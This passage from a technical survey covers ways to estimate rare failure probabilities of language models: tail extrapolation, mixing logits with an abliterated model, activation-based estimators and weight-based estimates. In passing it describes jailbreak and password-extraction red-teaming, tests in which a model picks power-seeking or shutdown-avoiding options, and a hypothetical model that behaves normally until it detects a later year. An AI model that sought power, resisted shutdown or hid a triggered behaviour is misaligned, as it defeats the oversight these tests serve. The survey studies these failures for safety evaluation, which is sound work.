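| 0.1% | −1.5 | 1.1% | Evaluation |
| 0.01% | −1.0 | 6.6% | Extrapolation |
| 0.001% | −0.5 | 19% | Extrapolation |

If the worst of 1,000 test queries fails about 1% of the time, a developer would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 to fail about 19% of the time.

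The same error in the score changes the failure probability by a much larger factor when that probability is low. Raising the score from −1.0 to −0.5 triples the probability, but raising it from −3.0 to −2.5 multiplies it by about 2,700, from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

### What extreme value theory supplies

Extreme value theory describes the largest of many random draws, much as the central limit theorem describes their average. Its main result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the suitably rescaled maximum of n independent draws. If the distribution of this maximum converges as n grows, the limit is one of three types. Heavy-tailed distributions lead to the Fréchet type, and many distributions with a fixed upper limit to the Weibull type. The Gumbel type covers many of those in between, including the normal and exponential distributions. For a Gumbel distribution, log S is almost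 exactly linear at high scores, which is why Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method.

The theorem doesn't determine which type a model's scores belong to. Jones and colleagues argue for Gumbel by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss changes predictably with the logarithm of the computing power used. They reason that picking the worst of n queries is also a form of optimization, so the worst score might rise in proportion to log n. The analogy makes the straight line plausible but doesn't prove it.

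A distribution of the Gumbel type can also still have a curved tail at the depths that matter in practice, when thresholds are plotted against the logarithm of the tail probability. The top 1% of a standard normal distribution starts at 2.33 and the top 0.1% at 3.09. A straight line through these points predicts that the top 0.001% starts at 4.62, but the true value is 4.26. A heavy tail curves the other way, which makes the forecast too low.

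The extrapolation also assumes that the evaluation set is large enough for its ten highest scores to lie in the tail, and that its queries come from the same distribution as those in deployment.

### Three forecasts from one line

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The first, worst-query risk, is the highest f(x) among n queries. They forecast it by converting Q(n) back into a probability. This risk matters most when an attacker can find the best prompt and reuse it.

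The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose f(x) exceeds a chosen level. In the example, the line implies that f(x) exceeds 10% for about one query in 21,000 and 50% for one in 5.4 million.

The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulation, drawing common queries from the evaluation results and rarer ones from the line. In the example, the worst of 10,000 queries fails 6.6% of the time, but the chance of at least one failure among the 10,000 replies is over 40%. With 100,000 queries, it is over 99%.

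Angell and colleagues forecast the worst query without fitting a line. If f(x) exceeds some level for a share s of the evaluated queries, the chance that it exceeds that level for at least one of n new queries is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the tail, but if f(x) doesn't exceed that level for any evaluated query, the forecast is zero for any n.

### How accurate the forecasts were

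For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine questions about biological agents. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit the dangerous information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual worst result. In most tests, f(x) was the probability that the model would output one specific harmful sentence, which they could compute without sampling.

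The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, which assumes that −log f(x) is log-normal. The second test in the table, on misaligned actions, is described below. Errors are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
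| Dangerous information: behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Although 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average if both figures cover the same forecasts. Some of the probabilities were as low as 10⁻⁴⁰, where small errors in the score have huge effects. More data reduced the average error from about 2.0 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000, and 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

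For safety, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline.

The test of misaligned actions used 100,000 system prompts, which are the instructions a developer gives a chatbot to set it up for a particular purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The very small errors for worst-query risk partly reflect easy cases. If a prompt in the evaluation makes the model choose the bad option more than half the time, the worst prompt in deployment can hardly be more than twice as bad. In cases without such a prompt, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline.

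Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it required 100 to 500 replies per query. They tested only substances for which early sampling had found no query with an f(x) of 50% or more. Their forecasts for the worst query had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the evaluation.

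The longest forecasts covered less than three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast requires running the larger test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion would span six orders of magnitude, and they have no data on how the error grows over that range. Their queries for each substance came from one model following one set of instructions, so the queries were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

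### Why forecasts come out too high or too low

An unbiased method would underestimate the risk half the time, so 34% points to a tendency to overestimate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces this tendency to how the method places scores on the line. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the score that one query in 1,001 exceeds. The share of queries exceeding the highest score does average one in 1,001, but the line uses the logarithm of that share, and the average logarithm corresponds to a share of about one in 1,800. The discrepancy is only about 5% for the tenth-highest score, so the scores seem to rise faster with n than they do.

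This happens even if the tail is perfectly straight. In the example above, forecasts from 1,000 queries to 100,000 would give an average score of about −0.04 instead of −0.5, or a failure probability of 35% instead of 19%. Other conventions for placing the scores can remove this bias, but the forecasts would still vary randomly from one evaluation set to the next.

The shape of the tail can also bias the forecast in either direction. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line at greater depths, as with a normal distribution, and too low if they rise faster.

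The most dangerous error occurs when the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of query. Suppose that one query in 20,000 uses a trick that makes the model fail 90% of the time, while all other queries follow the line in the example. There is a 95% chance that a sample of 1,000 evaluation queries contains none with the trick, and the tester would then still forecast a 19% failure rate for the worst of 100,000 queries. About five of those 100,000 would use the trick, and the model would fail on each of them 90% of the time. The forecast of behavior frequency would be even further off. Extrapolating the line gives one in 5.4 million as the share of queries on which the model fails more than half the time, which is about 270 times too low.

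Fitting the line better wouldn't solve this problem. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if the scores of common queries carry little information about the scores of rare ones, no method that uses only common queries can forecast the rare scores.

Their evidence from real prompts comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. They took prompts marked as toxic and defined f(x) as the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with Qwen3-0.6B, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

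An offensive first word is a narrow and fairly mild failure, and all the prompts come from one collection. Whether forecasts are too high or too low also depends on what the score measures. When Schwarzer and Niekum used the length of the reply as the score, forecasts for 50,000 WildChat prompts based on 5,000 were too high on average. The results for toxic prompts are still a strong reason not to treat the usual overestimate as a safety margin.

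### Training a model to fail predictably

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its tail easier to forecast. At each training step, they randomly split a set of inputs into a small group, standing in for the evaluation set, and a large group, standing in for deployment. They forecast the highest scores in the large group from the small one and train the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

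A model could also make the forecast more accurate by becoming riskier. In a trial with one fixed split and no safeguard against this, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any training signal that would raise an input's risk score.

The first experiment tested this in a password game, in which Qwen3-0.6B had a secret password and instructions never to reveal it. Most prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password, and 0.32% contained text optimized to break this model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually had no optimized prompts, while a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. In the second experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid, and rare layouts were full of traps. The table shows how much the squared forecast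 error fell on new passwords and layouts.

| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the forecast, model unchanged | below 6× | 6× |
| Training to reduce risk directly | below 6× | 15× |
| Training to reduce risk directly, forecast corrected | below 6× | 26× |
| Training for accurate forecasts | about 60× | 14× |
| Training for accurate forecasts, forecast corrected | about 75× | 52× |

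In the password game, the typical forecast error fell from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to 0.2. Both kinds of training also lowered the highest probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude, so making the model more predictable didn't make it less safe. On the grid, direct training reduced the forecast error just as well until the researchers added the correction.

The risk score in the password game covers only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this with 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. Before training, 388 of them revealed the password, including 170 that did so only after the first token, and none did after training.

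On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts ruined the models' replies. A later version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

These results don't show that the method can forecast unknown kinds of failure, because the researchers tested it only on kinds of input they had used in training. The optimized prompts and trap-filled layouts were missing from most of the small evaluation sets, but they were present in training. The method makes repeated forecasts from small samples more accurate for a developer who has already collected the rare cases once.

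### Extrapolating from a less safe model

For a single prompt, a tester can extrapolate from a model that fails more often. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, call their version Logit Path Extrapolation. They studied Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy, from which someone had removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests. Logits are the token scores that softmax turns into probabilities. At every token, the method mixes the logits of the two models,

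(1 − α) · abliterated + α · original,

and samples from the result. At α = 0 this is the abliterated model, and at α = 1 it is the original.

The procedure starts close to the original and lowers α in steps of 0.05, generating ten replies at each step, until at least half comply with the harmful request. It then moves back toward the original, generating up to 100 replies per step, and stops when none comply. Finally, it fits a straight line to the logarithms of the compliance rates and extends the line to α = 1 to get the estimate.

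A model that chooses whether to comply in a single token shows why a line might fit. Suppose the original complies with a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the abliterated copy with a probability of 90%. Mixing their logits makes the log odds of compliance change linearly with α. Small probabilities almost equal their odds, so the logarithm of the compliance rate is also almost linear in α when the rate is low. The rate is 6.9% at α = 0.3 and 1.5% at α = 0.4, and a line through these two points on a log scale gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ at α = 1, close to the true 10⁻⁶.

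Real replies have many tokens and can comply in many ways, so a straight line is not guaranteed to fit. Pernice and Aranguri observed that it does fit when compliance is well below 100%, but they warn that this pattern is empirical and may not hold elsewhere.

They tested Logit Path Extrapolation on requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, keeping only those the original model never complied with in 100 replies. They then separated the requests it complied with at least once in 100,000 replies from the rest. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen request from the first group than to one from the second. Logit Path Extrapolation matched the AUROC of random sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies.

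AUROC depends only on how a method ranks the requests. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would leave it unchanged, so the 30-fold saving is evidence that the method can find the riskier requests, not that its probabilities are correct. The saving was also measured on only one model, which has 4 billion parameters. The method beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling simply used the abliterated model as its proposal, whereas Angell and colleagues tune theirs to resemble the original model's failures.

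The less safe model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. A reader's comment on the post describes a hypothetical case where it doesn't. The original model calls users a "numbskull" once in a million replies and a "buffoon" ten times in a million, while an abliterated copy uses only the first insult, but often. As α falls, only "numbskull" becomes more common. The line then gives an estimate of one insult per million replies, when the true rate is 11 per million.

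Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested whether such extrapolations give the right probabilities. Their less safe model is the model before safety training. If it also fails too rarely, they move further away from the safety-trained model in steps, each of which adds the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. In one example, Qwen3-8B completes a line of code that compares two secret tokens. It fails if it uses a plain comparison instead of a function whose running time reveals nothing about the secret. A sample of 2,000 replies typically contains no failures before or after safety training, but at 4.5 steps beyond the earlier model, 124 of 1,024 replies failed.

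ALE needs only this one batch. For each failing reply, the two models' token probabilities show how quickly the reply would become less likely as the mixture moves back toward the safer model. The average over all failing replies is the slope s of the logarithm of the failure rate. If a share P* of replies fails in the batch, the estimated rate d steps back toward the safer model is

P* · exp(−s · d).

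The model after safety training is 5.5 steps away in this example. If the slope s were 1.8, the estimated failure rate would be 6 × 10⁻⁶. A 10% higher slope would lower that estimate by a factor of 2.7, so even a small error in the slope changes the estimate substantially over this distance.

Reichherzer and colleagues choose where to take the batch by measuring how far the mixture's output distribution has moved from the earlier model's, which doesn't require judging any replies. They use this distance to find a region where the logarithm of the failure rate should be rising steadily but hasn't started to level off.

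Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with large random samples, and 37 were within a factor of three. The method could estimate failure rates down to about 10⁻⁵ with around 1,000 judged replies, where random sampling can need hundreds of thousands. This comparison is much better evidence of accuracy than a ranking, but it covers only fine-tuned versions of fairly small models and failures that a program can recognize. Like Pernice and Aranguri, they treat the straight line as an empirical pattern.

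The same batch also yields an importance sampling estimate, which was more accurate than extrapolation for short expressions that can go wrong in only one way. Whole functions can go wrong in several ways, and the less safe mixture didn't always reproduce them all. For these, importance sampling sometimes missed by a wide margin. Extrapolation avoided these large errors when the batch came from a point where the failure rate hadn't leveled off. Both estimates require the full next-token probabilities of the model before and after safety training, which outside testers have only if the developer publishes or shares both versions.

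## Estimating rare failures from a model's internal activations

Importance sampling estimates zero if it never finds a failing input, and extrapolating from a less safe model works only if that model fails. Yet the probability of some events is easy to state even though nobody can find an input that causes them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, so a search would give an estimate of zero. But if the bits behave like independent coin flips, each hash has a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

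The accuracy of this estimate depends on the inputs. If they are random strings of 1,000 bits, about 2⁷⁴⁴ of them produce each hash, and the estimate is very accurate. If they are the 2⁸⁰ hexadecimal strings from the earlier example, almost all hashes have a probability of zero because no input produces them, and the rest have a probability of about 2⁻⁸⁰. The estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ is then correct as an average over all hashes but wrong for every individual hash.

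Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare failure from a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from its input to its output. The tester records the activations for ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates the probability, under that distribution, of activations that would cause the failure. This works even if none of the recorded inputs causes a failure. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) argues that examining a model's internals is more promising than only observing its outputs, because a model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

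### An experiment with known answers

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, compared two search methods with two kinds of activation extrapolation on three small transformers, which had one, two and four layers. The bad event was that the model gave a particular target token the highest score as the next token after a random prompt. They used eight prompt distributions, including hexadecimal strings, English words, Spanish text and fragments of Python code that always end with a colon. In all eight, each token is independent of the others, so most prompts are gibberish.

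For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² (4.3 billion) random prompts to measure how often each token came first. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each method a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) prompts. With that budget, random sampling has only a 0.7% chance of producing a token with probability 10⁻⁷ at least once. The measured probabilities are rough at the lower end, since a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

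Squared error would be a poor way to score the estimates. A 1% error on a probability of 10⁻⁵ and a hundredfold overestimate of a probability of 10⁻⁹ both give a squared error of about 10⁻¹⁴. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the true and estimated probabilities. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who is unsure of p minimizes the expected loss by reporting their mean estimate of p.

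Several methods often return an estimate of zero, which has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve, axᶜ + b, in which b replaces zeros with a small positive number. For each target token, they chose a, b and c to minimize the loss on the other target tokens, which requires knowing those tokens' true probabilities.

### Searching for prompts that produce the target

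Both search methods use importance sampling, as described earlier, and differ in how they construct the proposal distribution R.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes how often each token appears at each position. It uses gradients, which show approximately how much the target's score would rise if a given token stood at a given position. If sᵢ(x) is the average of this effect for token x at position i, the new probability is proportional to

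Pᵢ(x) · exp(sᵢ(x)/T),

where the temperature T controls how far R departs from P. With T = 1, a token that raises the target's score by 2.3 becomes about ten times as common relative to a token that has no effect.

The averages and R depend on each other, so the program refines them together. It starts with P, then draws 256 prompts and updates the averages, repeating these two steps 256 times. Each round gives an importance sampling estimate, and the final result is the mean of these estimates. Because ITGIS treats positions separately, it can miss a target that appears only when, for example, the last two tokens are the same.

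Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can take such combinations into account. It uses a distribution R in which the probability of a whole prompt is proportional to P(x) · exp(score/T), where the score is the target token's score after that prompt. MHIS can't draw from R directly, so it takes a random walk through the space of prompts. At each step, it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the prompts follow R in the long run. It discards the first part of the walk and computes the estimate from the rest. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that searches for jailbreaks.

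### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

Gaussian Logit Difference, the simplest method, records how far the target's score falls below the highest score on each random prompt. It then fits a normal distribution to these gaps and calculates the probability of a gap of zero or less. If the average gap is 10 points and the standard deviation is 2, a gap of zero is five standard deviations from the average, and the probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. A standard deviation of 2.2 would make the result nearly ten times as high. The estimate also depends on the gaps following a normal distribution far beyond the sampled range.

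Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on n random prompts and save the last activations before the token scores, which are 512 numbers per prompt.
2. Transform these vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Find the shortest vector that would make the model output the target. If activations were normally distributed, this would be the likeliest way for the target to appear.
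4. Split each saved vector into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b and count the share of combinations that produce the target.

The n real vectors thus give n² synthetic ones, so 65,536 prompts yield 4.3 billion combinations. For each b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so the program can sort the values of a once and look up how many lie in each interval instead of checking every combination.

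As a simplified example, suppose the target appears only when a and b are both unusually large, each of which happens for one prompt in 1,000. If they are independent, the target has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and 65,536 prompts will probably not produce it. But about 66 of those prompts will have a large a, and about 66 will have a large b. Pairing the a from each prompt with the b from every prompt gives about 4.3 billion synthetic combinations. Both values are large in about 4,300 of them, which gives the correct estimate of 10⁻⁶.

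If a and b are dependent, the estimate is biased. Suppose that b is large for 1% of the prompts where a is large, instead of 0.1%. The true probability is then 10⁻⁵, but QLD still gives 10⁻⁶. If a and b are never large together, the true probability is zero, but QLD again gives 10⁻⁶. The transformation in the second step doesn't prevent this bias because it removes only correlation, and uncorrelated numbers can still be dependent. For example, a normally distributed number with mean zero is uncorrelated with its own square, although it determines the square.

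The gain also depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the target. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, QLD needs about 32,000 samples if they contribute equally and about 100,000 if b counts twice as much as a. If only a contributes, it needs a billion, the same as random sampling. Larger samples can make up for an uneven split but not for dependence between the parts. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy improved at first but leveled off below that of the search methods, so they concluded that dependence was the main problem.

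### Which methods were most accurate

The table shows the average Itakura–Saito loss over the eight distributions. The first row gives the loss for the best single constant, which stands in for random sampling because sampling would nearly always find nothing.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (random sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
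| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The search methods did best, and Gaussian Logit Difference barely improved on a constant estimate. At least one search method beat QLD in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. The exception was Spanish text with the one-layer model. ITGIS was the best method for the smallest model but lost accuracy as the models grew, while MHIS did not. Wu and Hilton think that larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS can't represent.

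Even the best estimates were imprecise. MHIS had a loss of 1.48 on the four-layer model, which is what a method would get if all its estimates were 11 times too high or four times too low.

The setting is also far from the failures that developers worry about. A developer who feared one particular token could block it. Harmful replies usually have many tokens, and Wu and Hilton considered only the first token, chosen by greedy decoding. The search methods, as implemented, also require prompts with independent tokens. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* states that both activation methods could handle other prompt distributions without changes, and that more advanced search methods might have done better than ITGIS and MHIS.

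### Training a model to lower the estimate

Wu and Hilton remain interested in the less accurate activation methods because a developer can train a model to lower an estimate if that estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights.

Training a model to lower a search-based estimate of its failure probability amounts to adversarial training, the standard practice of searching for inputs that cause a failure and training the model to respond well to them. The estimate is a weighted sum over the failing inputs in the sample, so training can lower it only by changing what the model does on inputs like those. If the search finds no failing inputs, the estimate is already zero and the model learns nothing. Adversarial training also tends to protect poorly against failures that a different search method would find.

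An activation-based estimate is usually positive even if no input in the sample fails, so training could lower it. With Gaussian Logit Difference, training could widen the average gap between the target's score and the highest score, or make the gap vary less. Training could do this even for a model that outputs hashes, where adversarial training would have no examples to work with. But training would also exploit errors in the estimate. A model could lower its QLD estimate by making a and b more dependent, without becoming any safer. Wu and Hilton proposed this kind of training but did not test it.

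A related technique, latent adversarial training, also doesn't need an input that makes the model fail. It searches for small changes to the activations that would cause a failure and trains the model to behave well despite them.

### Scoring the estimates without a correction

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, with the same models and distributions. They objected to the fitted curve, because a tester who knew enough true probabilities to fit it would hardly need the estimates. They therefore scored the raw estimates, using a loss that stays finite at zero:

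p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p)/(t + h)^α dt, integrated from t = p to t = p̂.

The small constant h keeps the loss finite, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give about the same loss. With α = 2 and h = 0, the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

Parulekar and Liu also corrected a programming error in QLD, which improved its results, and added their own method, GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), which applies the staged approach described earlier to activations instead of prompts. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors from ordinary prompts, scores each by how far the target token is ahead of or behind the best other token, and keeps the top 40% at each stage. The rule for accepting random changes uses a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to ordinary activations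 instead of P. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 stages.

The table shows the average loss with α = 1.5. For comparison, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100 has a loss of about 16.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

This reverses Wu and Hilton's ranking. The search methods often found no prompt that produced the target and so estimated its probability as zero, which accounts for much of the change. With the value of h used here, an estimate of zero for a probability of 10⁻⁷ has a loss of about 330, but making h 100 times larger would reduce this to about 30. The size of the search methods' disadvantage therefore depends partly on the choice of h. A tester would also know that a failed search doesn't mean the event is impossible.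 The two rankings are compatible because they compare the methods under different conditions. After Wu and Hilton corrected the scale of the estimates, search gave more information about which tokens were likelier, but activation methods give better estimates when a tester has no true probabilities to correct them with.

The choice between the activation methods depends on which errors matter more. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token. With α = 2, which penalizes underestimates heavily, QLD had the lower average loss for all three models. GA-AMLS also took 300 to 400 times as long per estimate. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the least certain true probabilities, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5.

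GA-AMLS's estimates depend on the distribution it assumes for activations. In a check with 12 target tokens on hexadecimal prompts, the standard version, which assumes a heavy-tailed distribution, gave an estimate at least 1,000 times too low for one token. When a normal distribution was used instead, 11 of the 12 estimates were too low by at least that much. Repeating the runs wouldn't have revealed the problem, because estimates for the same token hardly varied between runs.

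Both activation methods can also count vectors that no prompt produces, so an estimate may be well above zero for a failure that can't happen. Checking this requires searching for a real prompt that causes the failure. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified limits.

### Using activations to guide sampling

Activations can also help a search instead of replacing it. Liu and colleagues use them to decide which partial replies to copy. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses them to define the stages of subset simulation without a hand-made score. It converts inputs or replies into vectors and derives the score from labeled examples of failures and normal cases, for example by measuring each vector's distance to the center of the failures. This makes the method easier to apply to new problems, but it requires labeled failures.

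They first tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits, estimating how often random changes to an image alter the classifier's answer. Over 100 images, the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with a conventional version of subset simulation, whose estimates were on average 2.4 times too high. However, the average failure probability was 0.4%, which is high enough to estimate to within 10% using about 25,000 random tests.

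Their second test was on jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B. A second language model rewrote harmful requests over up to 20 turns, and a third, Llama Guard, judged the replies and supplied the activations. Wang and colleagues assumed that a fraction η of users are attackers and that nobody else causes a failure, so the overall failure probability is η times the attackers' success rate. The attacks succeeded 5–25% of the time, so with η = 0.001 this probability was between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. For values of η from 0.001 to 0.1, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

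This is weak evidence that the method can estimate unknown risks. The failures are rare only because of the multiplication by η. The program also estimates the probability of a substitute event A, that a reply's activations lie close to those of known jailbreaks, and then multiplies by a correction factor. With T for an actual jailbreak, the factor is

precision/recall = Pr(T | A)/Pr(A | T) = Pr(T)/Pr(A).

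Measuring the factor on labeled data from the target distribution requires already having the information the method is supposed to provide. When Wang and colleagues applied the factor from one kind of attack to another, the error was about 42%. Measuring it again for the new attack reduced the error to 2.9%.

They also prove that, under an assumption about the sampling, the estimate for A is at most 1/δ times the true value with confidence 1 − δ, or 20 times at 95% confidence. The proof doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the true value, and underestimates matter more for a safety claim.

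### Estimates from the weights alone

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center has aimed to calculate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same computing time. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose a judge reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough for a rough estimate of the three probabilities, and about 300 million would be needed to estimate each to within 10%. Observing the catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸ samples.

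The Center has measured results for a much simpler case. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their program starts from the known input distribution and calculates approximately how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input.

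To do this, the program tracks cumulants, which are numbers that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how the distribution differs from a normal one, including dependence that correlation doesn't measure, such as the dependence between a number and its square. This lets the program account for some of the dependence that QLD ignores. Tracking higher orders makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough, but takes more computation.

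For networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the program were as accurate as random sampling that used about 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the factor was 10 to 100. With eight, the program did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count operations. The program often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers hadn't optimized it.

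To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the last hidden layer exceeds a high threshold. Their program used about as many operations as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. For events with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, its relative error was below 30%. Random sampling would need about six million inputs to match that accuracy. The program outperformed all the tested alternatives for events with probabilities down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

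They also trained a small network to imitate another by minimizing an estimate of this kind instead of an average over samples. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The test didn't involve a rare failure, so it doesn't show whether such training can prevent one.

None of these results yet applies to a trained model. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method starts from normal distributions and tracks the simplest departures from them. Training can make more complicated departures important, and the method would need additional information about which to track. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists two other missing pieces: tools that identify structure as training adds it to the weights, and a way to handle input distributions known only from many examples, such as the prompts people send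 to ChatGPT.

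## How each guarantee weakens when the inputs change

Tests and estimates describe how often a system fails on inputs from the tested distribution P. In use, inputs come from a deployment distribution Q, which differs from P if users change, attackers choose the inputs, or the system's own actions affect its later inputs. How tightly a small failure probability under P bounds the failure probability under Q depends on what the developer knows about how P and Q differ. The examples below start from a failure probability of P(B) = 10⁻⁶ and assume that the model and the judge stay the same.

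The chatbot in the earlier example makes mistakes only in drug-dose conversions. It gets 1% of them dangerously wrong, and conversions make up one prompt in 10,000 under P, so its failure rate is 10⁻⁶. If a hospital installs the chatbot and 10% of its staff's prompts ask for a conversion, the failure rate rises to 10% of 1%, or 10⁻³. A developer who doesn't know which prompts fail can't calculate this increase, but can still put an upper limit on the new failure rate.

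### Four bounds on the new failure rate

Let L(x) = Q(x)/P(x) be the density ratio, which is how many times likelier input x is in deployment than in testing. With f(x) for the per-query failure probability, the new failure rate is

Q(B) = Σ Q(x)f(x) = Σ P(x)L(x)f(x).

If no input is more than K times as likely under Q as under P, replacing L(x) with K gives Q(B) ≤ K·P(B). In the hospital, dose conversions become 1,000 times as common and other prompts become slightly rarer, so K = 1,000 and the bound is 10⁻³. The bound equals the true failure rate in this case because all the failures occur on dose conversions.

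K has to cover every input. A single prompt that becomes a million times likelier makes this bound useless, even if hardly anyone sends it. Three other measures of distribution shift average over inputs instead:

- The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (L(x) − 1)² under P. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits Q(B) to the square root of the average of L(x)², which is 1 + χ², times P(B).
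- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln L(x) under Q, in units called nats. Recording only whether each test fails, and ignoring everything else about it, can't increase this divergence. What remains is at least Q(B)·ln(1/P(B)) − ln 2, and solving for Q(B) gives the bound.
- The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. The failure rate can't rise by more than this.

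| Measure of the shift | Bound on Q(B) | Example | Bound in the example | Bound for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
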